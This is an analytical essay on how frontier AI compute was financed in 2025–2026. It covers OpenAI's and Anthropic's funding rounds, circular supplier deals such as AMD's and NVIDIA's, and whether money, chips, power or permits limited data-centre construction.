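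The February documents gave some reasons. The cost of running models for users had quadrupled in 2025, and OpenAI had paid high prices for extra capacity when demand was higher than it expected. It also planned to spend nearly $440 billion on training, about two thirds of the compute total. At the same time, OpenAI had raised its revenue forecasts by about 27%, but costs grew faster.

The reasons for the July increase are less clear. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the later figure includes infrastructure, so part of the 43% rise since February may come from a change of definition. The July figures give little support for Stan's other suggestion, that spending could rise while the cash burn fell because partners finance much of the construction. OpenAI expected $840 billion of revenue, $856 billion of compute spending and, according to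 Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, $262 billion of other spending. Total spending exceeds revenue by exactly the projected cash burn of $278 billion, so OpenAI seems to expect to pay the full $856 billion itself by 2030. Partners' financing may only let OpenAI pay later within that period.

Higher expected revenue is a more likely explanation for the smaller burn. The business lines in the February forecast add up to about $283 billion of revenue in 2030, compared with $350 billion in the July presentation. If OpenAI reached only the lower figure and didn't cut costs, it would have to raise another $67 billion for that year alone.

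### Who bought the shares in 2026

OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round in February and a new total of $122 billion for the same round in March. Investors valued the company at $730 billion before the new money, so the $122 billion brought it to the $852 billion valuation that OpenAI reported in March. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and NVIDIA and the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each. However, OpenAI gets $35 billion of Amazon's money only if it lists its shares or achieves artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Sam Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026.

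OpenAI's autumn round was much harder. It set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). It had received about $11 billion by 6 November. It made the cut during a fall in AI shares. Investors had also become worried about infrastructure spending and possible new obstacles to data centres after the American midterm elections, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

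At the lower valuation, raising the full $30 billion would have meant selling 2.3% of OpenAI instead of 2.1%. That difference is too small to explain why OpenAI cut the target by at least a third, so investors were probably unwilling to supply the full amount near that price. The missing $10 billion to $15 billion would pay for about a gigawatt of compute for a year at the $13 billion per gigawatt-year that OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025.

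OpenAI's forecasts require far more. Even counting the March round and a full $20 billion from the autumn one, $136 billion of the planned cash burn has no source of funding apart from any cash the company already had. Raising that by selling shares would give new investors about 10% of the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation, or 18% at half that valuation. Under OpenAI's plan, the March money will run out by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*.

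Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, went ahead on schedule, and trading began on 19 November 2026. The company priced the shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and sold about 19% more of them than planned. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the public sale raised $81.3 billion and a private placement, a direct sale to selected companies, raised another $26 billion. The founders received about $2 billion of this for shares they sold, which leaves Anthropic about $105 billion before fees. That would cover a year and a half of its compute commitments at the rate due over the 12 months from September.

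Anthropic's valuation was uncertain before its shares began trading. Investors had talked of up to $2 trillion in early October, but of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. The shares ended their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, but some of the demand had little to do with Anthropic's prospects. Funds that track share indices may buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

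OpenAI's reduced round and Anthropic's enlarged one came two weeks apart, so investors had not stopped funding frontier AI. They preferred Anthropic, which had higher revenue and much smaller losses. Some may also have saved cash for Anthropic's listing, and OpenAI had tried to secure its investors before that listing. Anthropic may need less equity later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that he hopes for an investment-grade rating and would like to use debt. That would give the company direct access to the bond investors who now fund its suppliers.

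Sovereign wealth funds and other state-backed investors supply less of this money than their publicity suggests. MGX, a technology investor backed by Abu Dhabi, joined both of OpenAI's 2026 rounds, and a wider group from the United Arab Emirates joined the second. But Amazon, NVIDIA and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the March round and individuals more than $3 billion, so MGX and all the other funds together put in at most about $9 billion. Humain, an AI company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI in February as part of a $20 billion round. State-backed investors can wait many years for a return. Most of them also don't sell chips or cloud services to the developer, so even small investments from them are useful evidence of outside demand for the shares.

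### One circular deal from start to finish

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. The chip maker AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock, and Anthropic expects to buy more than $20 billion of computing capacity from AMD. Suppose AMD invests the full $5 billion at the IPO price and Anthropic buys exactly $20 billion of equipment:

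| Stage | Cash | Shares | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD invests | AMD pays Anthropic $5bn | AMD receives about 60 million shares, 0.3% of the company | none |
| AMD delivers, from 2027 | Anthropic pays AMD $20bn as capacity arrives | no change | Anthropic receives $20bn of AMD systems |
| Result | AMD is $15bn ahead, before the cost of making the chips | AMD owns 0.3% of Anthropic | Anthropic has the systems |

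AMD reports $20 billion of sales, but $5 billion of that is money it invested in Anthropic. In effect, AMD has sold its equipment for three quarters cash and one quarter Anthropic shares. The timing helps Anthropic because it can use the $5 billion before the main bills are due. It still has to raise the other $15 billion from customers or other investors.

AMD's risks also tend to occur together. If demand for AI falls and Anthropic's shares lose half their value, AMD loses $2.5 billion on its stake just when Anthropic is most likely to delay payment. A supplier with no stake in Anthropic would face only the risk of delayed payment.

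Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in his speech of 16 November 2026 that hyperscalers and GPU makers had invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and neoclouds in this way. According to Asianet Newsable's account of the speech, he called the sums small for the investors but "critical for the smaller firms receiving the investments". The $100 billion is the amount invested, not the value of the stakes. At the IPO price, Amazon's 14.7% of Anthropic and Google's 13.7% were together worth about $306 billion. Barr's figure also predates the $26 billion placement, whose buyers included Google, NVIDIA, AMD and Microsoft.

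The investments are small compared with the contracts. Even the whole placement equals 3% of Anthropic's commitments. Amazon and NVIDIA's $80 billion in OpenAI's March round is 9% of OpenAI's planned compute spending, or 5% without Amazon's conditional money. Developers will have to get most of the cash elsewhere, although a well-known supplier's investment may persuade others to invest.

### NVIDIA's guarantee in Ohio

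A supplier can also help a developer without giving it cash, by promising to pay a landlord or lender if the developer defaults. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that NVIDIA was discussing a guarantee of roughly $250 billion for a 10-gigawatt site in southern Ohio, which SoftBank was developing for OpenAI. The project could cost more than $500 billion including chips, according to Mint's *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $250 billion financing*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that NVIDIA was also considering $350 billion of chip financing.

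NVIDIA signed a smaller deal on 17 August that capped its guarantees at $105 billion for an initial 4.25 gigawatts. NVIDIA also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, SoftBank's development company. OpenAI took a 20-year lease, and NVIDIA became the site's only chip supplier.

The headline figure for NVIDIA's support fell by more than half between the July proposal and the August agreement, mainly because NVIDIA agreed to back a smaller first phase, with an option to expand to 8 gigawatts. Its support per gigawatt hardly changed, going from $25 billion to $24.7 billion, if the two reports measured capacity in the same way.

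NVIDIA's guarantee has two parts, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026). One covers some of the lease and power payments, and the other is a residual value guarantee like Meta's at Hyperion. If OpenAI defaults on its rent and the owner can't recover the agreed minimum by leasing or selling the building to someone else, NVIDIA pays the shortfall. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, therefore describes the guarantee as support for the buildings rather than for OpenAI's rent. The practical difference is modest, because a default by OpenAI would trigger the payment.

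The guarantee lets lenders rely partly on NVIDIA's finances instead of OpenAI's, which should allow SB Energy to borrow more, and more cheaply. It doesn't remove construction risk. Perera (2026), who has read the filings, reports in *Who Pays First* that each of the nine buildings gets its guarantee only once it is finished and ready for use, and that NVIDIA expects the first guarantee to take effect in its financial year starting on 31 January 2028. Perera also found that a landlord may sell a building and keep the right to NVIDIA's payments. A bank that lent to the buyer would then have no claim on NVIDIA if OpenAI failed.

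NVIDIA's support made the project easier to finance but didn't complete the financing. In August, SB Energy had not settled how much equity and debt it would use to pay for the site. By late November, it had filed the signed guarantee for the first building, and NVIDIA had made no payments under its guarantees.

### A bridge to real demand, or a source of it?

Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, denied that the Ohio deal was circular. He said NVIDIA was securing sites that OpenAI could upgrade with each new generation of chips. In this view, suppliers help developers get capacity that they have to order well before customers pay for it.

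Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence that outside financing can support a developer until its revenue catches up with its compute spending. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about $2 on compute for every dollar of revenue; a year later, it spent 55 cents. Investors and suppliers covered the gap until revenue exceeded compute costs. If Anthropic had ordered only the compute its early 2025 revenue could support, it would have had much less to sell in 2026. However, Khaleej Times reports that computing costs rose by another $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that revenue per dollar of compute fell.

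Critics think supplier support makes demand look larger than it is. Their argument fits OpenAI, which spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, not counting share-based pay, and has cut prices to win customers. Some of those customers would presumably buy less if they had to cover the full cost. NVIDIA hopes to earn up to $600 billion from OpenAI by 2030, and it offers guarantees that help OpenAI order the chips. Orders made on these terms are weak evidence that customers want that much computing power.

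Danni Hewson of the investment platform AJ Bell told Reuters that some circular financing was inevitable in an industry with so few companies, and that the real test was whether the investments earned a decent return. Anthropic's early returns are good enough that its financing is better described as a bridge to future revenue. The same case for OpenAI depends on its revenue growing almost tenfold between 2026 and 2030, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of its demand would remain without investors' help.

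Supplier support brings construction forward in both cases, but the cases would differ if investors withdrew before OpenAI's revenue caught up. If they withdrew in 2027, NVIDIA's first guarantee in Ohio would not yet be in effect, so SB Energy and its lenders would have to decide whether to finish buildings for a tenant that might not be able to pay.

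## Is money the limit, or chips, power and building time?

The buildings planned for OpenAI in Ohio need lenders, but they also need chips, electricity and years of construction. A binding constraint is the input whose relaxation would raise output now. Since a data centre needs all of its inputs together, the scarcest one sets the total:

capacity opened = the smallest of (money ÷ cost per gigawatt, chips, power, finished buildings)

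Suppose a company has enough money for 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of data-center capacity, finished buildings for 1.3 GW, chips for 1.2 GW and power for 1 GW. Power limits it to opening 1 GW. Another $10 billion would add no capacity unless it got the company power sooner, while another 0.1 GW of power would add 0.1 GW of capacity at once.

Money can buy more of the other inputs, usually at a higher price and after a delay. Power could therefore be the limit this year even if money determines how much power is available in 2030.

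| Evidence | If money binds | If physical inputs bind |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | buyers cancel and chips go unsold | makers sell out and buyers order years ahead |
| Prices of memory, turbines and power | fall or stop rising | rise |
| Funded projects | start on time | wait for power, permits or equipment |
| Rental prices of chips | fall, if AI developers run out of money | rise |

If neoclouds lose access to loans while their customers still have cash, fewer chips go into service and rental prices rise, just as they would in a chip shortage. Rental prices alone don't distinguish the two cases, so one also has to check whether chips are going unsold.

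### Chips and memory

There is little sign of unsold chips. NVIDIA had $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Sellers often say this, but NVIDIA has also increased its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity, from $119 billion at the end of April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October.

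Memory seems to be especially tight. NVIDIA attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts, and its memory commitments had already reached $160 billion in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Prices are rising too. NVIDIA has honoured old orders at the agreed prices while its costs rose, so it expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to 71% or 72%. That would reduce its gross profit by about $4 billion on the $130 billion of revenue it forecasts for the current quarter. It plans to change its prices in the next financial year to recover some of the cost.

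NVIDIA's investments in its customers and its guarantees for them could make demand look stronger than it is. The guarantees could cost up to $118 billion, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026), though $105 billion of that is for the Ohio site. NVIDIA also has $32 billion of agreements that give it a share of neoclouds' rental income. Excluding Ohio, the guarantees and agreements total $45 billion, less than half of one quarter's data-centre revenue. Hyperscale customers, most of which need no such help, bought $60.1 billion of NVIDIA's products in the quarter. Without NVIDIA's support, demand would be lower but probably still high enough to use up the supply.

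While chips are sold out, one buyer's failed loan mostly changes who gets them. If a neocloud can't pay for $5 billion of chips, NVIDIA can ship them to another customer that has a building ready, and the world's compute stock grows by the same amount. Total construction falls only if so many buyers lose their funding that chips go unsold.

### Rental prices and order backlogs

By October 2026, renting an H200 chip cost 160% more than in January, a B200 120% more and an older H100 35% more. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* takes these figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used prices from Ornn Data. The shortage seems to have begun in the spring, because in the first quarter H100 and B200 rents had fallen to about 23% below their January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). AI shares fell sharply in October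 while rents were still rising, so investors' doubts hadn't yet weakened demand for chips.

Measures of H100 rental prices can differ by almost as much as those prices have risen since January. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, 29% above the index of actual transactions.

The newest chips cost far more to rent. On 28 November, the implied price of a B300 was $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), or about $95,000 a year at full use. With 72 of these chips in each GB300 rack, Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion campus costs about $97,000 per chip, including the building and power equipment. An owner who rented out every chip at the November price would recover that in little more than a year, before running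 costs. Large customers on long contracts pay much less. The $13 billion per gigawatt-year that OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025 would be about $3.50 an hour per chip at such a site. Even so, few investors would turn down returns like these because of an extra percentage point of interest. If they aren't building more, either they can't borrow at all or they can't get the chips and powered buildings. Strong chip sales make the second explanation more likely.

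Order backlogs are harder to interpret, because customers could be signing fewer contracts for lack of money or because the cloud company has no spare capacity to sell. At the end of September, Microsoft's commercial customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future services, 73% more than a year earlier but slightly less than in June. New bookings fell 12% from a year earlier, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026).

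The second explanation fits Microsoft's other results better. Revenue from Azure, its cloud service, grew 48%, and Microsoft expects growth of 49% to 50% in the next quarter, according to *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026). The analyst Dan Ives, quoted in The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room*, wrote that demand had filled the new capacity.

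Microsoft also spent only $45.2 billion on capex that quarter after forecasting more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). It still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow, so a lack of cash can't explain the shortfall. About three quarters of the capex went on short-lived equipment (The Straits Times, 2026, *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business*), so a few late shipments could explain it. Microsoft may also have chosen to spend the money later.

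### Power and permits

American developers have asked utilities for 1,066 GW of data-centre connections, or 83% of the country's utility-scale generating capacity. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to only about 28% of that requested capacity, according to TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* (2026). The queue exaggerates the shortage because developers file the same project with several utilities, and speculators apply without a site or a tenant.

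Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, began requiring credit guarantees and payments from developers who wanted a connection. The data-centre demand it considered highly probable then fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW. Much of the difference was probably duplicate or speculative, but some may have been real projects that couldn't get power because their owners couldn't afford the guarantees.

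Prices are better evidence of a shortage than requests. PJM, the largest American grid operator, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. This summer's auction reached the price cap for the third time in a row and still left PJM 6.8 GW short of its reliability target. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that the auction attracted only about 525 MW of new supply, while forecast demand had risen by about 2 GW.

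High electricity prices may not bring enough new power plants in time, for two reasons. New gas turbines take five to seven years to arrive, and each new plant lowers the price that existing plants receive. For example, a company that sells 10 GW of power at $50 per megawatt-hour earns $500,000 an hour. If adding 1 GW pushes the price down to $45, the company earns only $495,000 an hour from the larger fleet and also has to pay for the new plant. It may therefore stop building even though demand is still growing.

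Data centres could easily pay more for electricity. In Crosier and colleagues' simplified model of Texas, wholesale prices would double in ten years if nobody added any supply. In Epoch AI's cost model, doubling a data centre's power bill would raise its total yearly cost by only about 7%. The limit is how soon a site can get a grid connection or generators, and offering more money may only move that site ahead of someone else's.

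National averages make the power shortage hard to judge. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) cites figures from the insurance broker Howden showing that data-centre power demand has grown 19% a year since 2000, compared with 2% for the grid. Data centres made up about 5% of national demand in 2025, so 19% growth adds roughly one percentage point to that demand each year, about half of the grid's yearly growth. The difference in growth rates does not mean that demand is ten times supply, although the title of TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* implies it. The shortage is worse where data centres cluster, as in PJM's part of Virginia.

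TechRadar also reports that new factories should ease hardware shortages by late 2027 or early 2028. Turbines ordered today would arrive years after that, so power could replace memory and chips as the main limit.

Permit problems can stop even a well-funded project. New Mexico regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, and Oracle issued a force majeure notice, which can protect a company financially when events outside its control keep it from meeting a contract. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Google also had to halt work on two sites in Finland, and that permit delays threaten a Microsoft project in Michigan. The analytics firm Orennia estimates that about 191 GW of planned American capacity has faced new political risk since November's midterm elections, as cited in Wilden (2026), *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*.

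Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that skilled workers are also scarce, and cites Goldman Sachs's forecast that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity will open. Physical shortages won't necessarily cause all of the shortfall. First-time developers are behind almost half of the American pipeline, and some of their projects would have failed even without shortages.

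The evidence suggests that physical inputs limited the industry's overall pace in late 2026. Money was still the limit for some companies, especially neoclouds with weak credit.

### China, where money can't buy the newest chips

American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, and NVIDIA's forecast includes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China. A Chinese company with unlimited credit therefore couldn't simply order 100,000 of NVIDIA's latest chips, while an American company could get them by waiting its turn. Chinese companies can use chips in Southeast Asia, but the US Commerce Department is cracking down on shipments there, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge*.

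H100 rents in China appear too low for chips to be the only limit there. In October 2026, a provider in eastern China offered H100s on a five-year contract for about 14.58 yuan per chip-hour, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. That is a little over $2, less than the $2.74 in the transaction index above. A buyer in Beijing offered about 5% more than the provider was asking, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*.

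Longer contracts are cheaper, so the Chinese and American rental prices aren't directly comparable. Chinese customers may also have less money to spend or be using domestic chips instead. The export controls clearly limit how many advanced chips China can buy, but these prices don't show that the shortage is more severe there than in the United States.

### Why larger clusters take longer

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in developers' compute stock would soon slow because larger projects take longer to deliver usable capacity after the decision to build.

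| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30m | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30m–$1bn | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3bn | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10bn–$30bn | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory significantly upgraded | $30bn | 2 years |
| Have a new cutting-edge chip factory built | $300bn | 4–5 years |

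From the first row to the last, investment rises about ten-thousandfold and lead time rises by four to five years, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase in investment.

Longer lead times also mean that investors learn later whether a project has paid off. Epoch AI assumes that, because returns are so uncertain, they will fund expansion in stages rather than a thousandfold increase at once. They would pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait until the new models are earning money, and then decide whether to continue, with a longer wait at each larger stage.

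OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

A simple calculation gives about the same delay. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 5.3 yearly steps of 2.2-fold growth, and each step adds 0.34 years to the lead time. If every step has to wait for all the extra lead time built up so far, the total delay is:

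delay = 0.34 × 5.3² / 2 ≈ 4.8 years

The delay depends heavily on how investors divide the expansion. If they funded it in tenfold stages, they would wait fewer times and the delay would be about 1.7 years. Epoch AI is also uncertain about the lead times. In one passage it says they grow by eight months with each tenfold expansion, and considers four months plausible. If investors funded the expansion in yearly steps, those figures would imply delays of 3.2 and 1.6 years.

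This argument is about the whole compute stock. Epoch AI expected that developers could still increase the training compute of their largest models fivefold a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their chips for training.

### How has the argument held up?

Spending hasn't slowed so far. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, and the hyperscalers' capex roughly doubled. Some of the increase paid for more expensive chips rather than more computing capacity. One year is also a weak test, because the formula above gives a delay of only about two months after the first step.

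Companies have been less cautious than Epoch AI assumed. Anthropic had committed to about $900 billion of spending when its annualised revenue was $81 billion, so it was committing to later stages long before it knew the returns on earlier ones. If other developers do the same, waiting for returns will delay them less than Epoch AI predicted. But Epoch AI's lead times may be too short. It allowed two to three years for a very large power plant, but a gas turbine alone now takes five to seven.

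Some builders have been much faster than the table suggests. xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. That pace may not be possible at larger sites. Colossus needed around 300 MW in 2025. Meta's Hyperion is several times larger and will take four to five years.

Developers can also apply for permits before they have funding, so that part of the lead time passes while investors are still deciding, though they risk wasting the application costs. Opening a site in stages shortens the wait for the first returns. Better tests of a model's economic value might let investors estimate returns before anyone uses the model. Epoch AI considered most of these possibilities and still expected a slowdown, though perhaps a smaller one.

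### How delays and financing affect each other

Suppose a one-gigawatt campus like Van Nieuwerburgh's is complete and full of chips, but its power connection is late. At a 6% cost of capital, financing the $41 billion investment costs $205 million a month. The computing equipment, which cost $28 billion and lasts five years, loses another $467 million in value each month. A six-month delay therefore costs about $4 billion, a tenth of the price of the campus. The owner could avoid most of this by ordering chips later, but might lose its place in the queue.

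A project can also lose its financing if it is delayed. Hindustan Times reports that Kress warned some guarantees NVIDIA had arranged would lapse if the data centres ran late or failed to find other funding. A developer waiting for a permit could then lose the guarantee that made lenders willing to fund it.

Money can also ease physical limits if it arrives early enough. NVIDIA's long contracts give memory makers a reason to expand, and Kress said the company might also pay suppliers in advance to speed up that expansion. Observer reports that NVIDIA will prioritize its customers' needs for land, power and buildings so that they have somewhere to install its chips. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its own sites, which reduces its dependence on the grid but makes it dependent on gas supplies.

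The lag also applies to cutbacks. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, so if suppliers lost their long-term contracts in 2027, the main effect on chip supply might not appear until 2029.

### Can physical supply support growth until 2030?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that power and chips can probably support current growth in training compute until 2030. If recent trends continue, the largest training runs that year will need 4 to 16 GW. The report expects the United States to build enough power capacity for runs of around 10 GW.

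A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, but an AI company can get more chips sooner by buying a larger share of the existing supply. One study estimates that one company might own 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. By 2030, chip production could support training runs with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, ten times more than current growth would require.

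That leaves a wide margin for chips but a narrow one for power, since 10 GW is well below the top of the 4 to 16 GW range. The review appeared in February 2026, before rents began to rise and PJM held its latest auction. Its conclusion may still be right, because it concerns the largest single training runs. These can keep growing even if the industry's total capacity grows more slowly, as long as one developer can get enough chips.

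Bengio and colleagues add the condition that investment must continue at similar levels. They don't know whether it will, and call this a major reason why AI capabilities in the coming years are uncertain. At about $40 billion per gigawatt, a 4 to 16 GW cluster would cost $160 billion to $640 billion.

The whole industry will need much more than that. S&P Global Energy estimates that data centres worldwide must add more than 60 GW by the end of 2030 just to house the GPU servers it expects manufacturers to ship. American utilities have made firm commitments for about 128 GW, or 12% of the 1,066 GW that developers requested, though not all of it will arrive by 2030. At the same price per gigawatt, building and equipping 60 GW would cost about $2.4 trillion, and investors would have to keep providing the money even in years when credit is tight.

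## What happened to construction when financing tightened?

Between November 2025 and December 2026, investors became more cautious about AI debt several times. Borrowers often had to pay more or look for other lenders, but the best-documented construction delays came from problems with power and permits.

### How Oracle's Michigan site changed backers

Amazon sold $15 billion of bonds on 17 November 2025. Investors had placed orders for about $80 billion, then cut them to $47 billion once they saw the final price, according to The Business Times' *AI bubble and growth fears are creeping into US credit markets* (2025). A drop of about 20% would have been normal. The sale still went ahead because the remaining orders were three times what Amazon needed. Applied Digital's $2.35 billion of notes, sold that month at 97 cents on the dollar, fell to 94 cents before recovering to 96. The noteholders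 bore that loss because the company had already received its money.

Oracle ran into more serious trouble a month later. The Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, the main backer of Oracle's largest data-centre projects, would not finance a one-gigawatt site in Saline Township, Michigan, that was expected to cost $10 billion. OpenAI had announced the site seven weeks earlier. Blue Owl was worried about Oracle's rising debt and AI spending, according to Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* (2025).

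The developer, Related Digital, found other investors. Related Digital (2026) announced on 24 April that it and funds affiliated with Blackstone would provide the equity, and that funds managed by PIMCO would anchor long-term, fixed-rate debt. The budget had risen to $16 billion. Much of the increase may reflect a larger site. CBS News' *$16 billion data center campus in Saline Township secures financing, construction underway* gives the capacity as 1,383 megawatts, which puts the cost per gigawatt at about $11.6 billion, up from $10 billion. Both budgets are too low to include most of the chips.

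Replacing Blue Owl took about four months, but the site didn't stand idle for all of that time. Michigan's utility regulator approved the power contracts in December. When Related Digital announced the new financing, it described major construction as "well underway", although the deal had not yet closed, so other money must have paid for the early work. Oracle was still promoting the campus to local people in late September 2026, according to WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026). None of these announcements gives a completion date, so it is unclear whether the opening has slipped. Four months is a reasonable upper estimate of the delay that Blue Owl's withdrawal caused, and the true figure may be close to zero.

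Blue Owl was still willing to fund other Oracle projects. Late in 2025, it invested several billion dollars in Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus that Oracle is renting to supply OpenAI.

### What Oracle's default insurance cost, and what Oracle did

In August 2025, insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years cost 0.43% of the insured sum per year. A year later, it cost 2.13%. The cost of insuring Alphabet's debt rose much less, from 0.33% to 0.56%, according to Mint, so most of Oracle's increase was specific to Oracle.

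The price of a credit default swap gives a rough yearly probability of default:

probability of default ≈ yearly price / (1 − share of the debt recovered)

If lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, an insurance price of 0.43% implies a 0.7% chance of default each year, or 3.5% over five years. A price of 2.13% implies a 3.6% chance each year, or about 16% over five years. These figures overstate the chance of default that lenders expect, because the price also pays the insurer for bearing the risk. The increase still shows a large change in opinion about a company with an investment-grade rating.

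Oracle already had less room for error than its rivals. In July 2026, Moody's rated it Baa2 with a negative outlook, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Moodys says unprecedented AI spending threatens credit quality of Amazon, Meta, Alphabet* (2026). That rating is two notches above high yield. Since November 2025, Oracle's bonds had yielded more than those of almost any other investment-grade technology company, according to Investor.bg's *Потокът от AI облигации допълнително засилва натиска върху пазарите*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

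Oracle changed how it raised money. In February 2026, it said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year, about half of it from shares and securities that convert into shares, and would sell ordinary bonds only once. Invesco counted $25 billion of Oracle bonds for 2026, which is consistent with that plan. Selling shares is an expensive way to raise money when investors are nervous, but it gives lenders more protection against losses. Oracle also kept relying on landlords. In Michigan, outside investors paid for the campus, while Oracle paid for battery storage and agreed to pay rent.

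These steps didn't restore lenders' confidence, since the insurance still cost 2.13% six months after the announcement. But there is no sign that Oracle cut its building plans. Its contract with OpenAI averages $60 billion a year. Selling another $25 billion of bonds at a yield two percentage points higher would add $500 million a year in interest, less than 1% of that income. Oracle has more reason to fear losing OpenAI as a customer, or losing its investment-grade rating, than paying higher interest.

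At Project Jupiter, a physical problem led to credit trouble. Banks lent the project $18 billion in late 2025, which, with Blue Owl's equity, allowed construction to start. Permit problems later delayed its power supply. By 18 September 2026, banks were quoting the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. Lenders would lose $1.8 billion if they sold all the loans at 90 cents. The prospect of that loss gives the banks a reason to be stricter about the next loan, though it doesn't take back money the project has already spent.

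### The selloff of autumn 2026

In the quarter to September, the ten-year US Treasury yield had its steepest rise of the century, according to The Business Times' *Market sell-off, rising rates test AI data centre deal boom* (2026). OpenAI then postponed its share listing until 2027, and Anthropic's quarterly sales growth slowed, according to Mint's *AI spending vs returns*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was bringing in $20 billion a year less than its earlier statements had suggested.

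Investors treated borrowers very differently. Reuters examined 110 bonds due between 2029 and 2033 and measured how far their spreads over benchmark bonds had widened in three months. Head Topics' *AI Debt Selloff Highlights Risks in Data Center Projects* reports the median widening for each group of bonds. The last column converts these medians into interest.

| Borrower | Rise in spread, percentage points | Extra interest per year on $1bn of new debt |
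|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 | $1.5m |
| Chip makers | 0.30 | $3.0m |
| Black Pearl Compute, whose tenant is Amazon | 0.61 | $6.1m |
| All data-centre projects | 1.18 | $11.8m |
| Oracle | 1.78 | $17.8m |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, whose tenant is CoreWeave | 2.90 | $29.0m |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 5.57 | $55.7m |

Tighter financing hardly affected the four strongest hyperscalers, which had kept selling bonds as yields rose. For a decade through 2025, highly rated companies tended to sell fewer bonds when borrowing became more expensive, but in 2026 yields and sales rose together, according to *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* (Vossos, 2026). Strategists at the hedge fund Sona Asset Management estimated that a further rise of 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points in spreads would mainly lead hyperscalers to borrow for shorter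 periods. Other companies held back. In one October week, American companies sold $11.4 billion of investment-grade bonds, when dealers had expected $25 billion to $30 billion.

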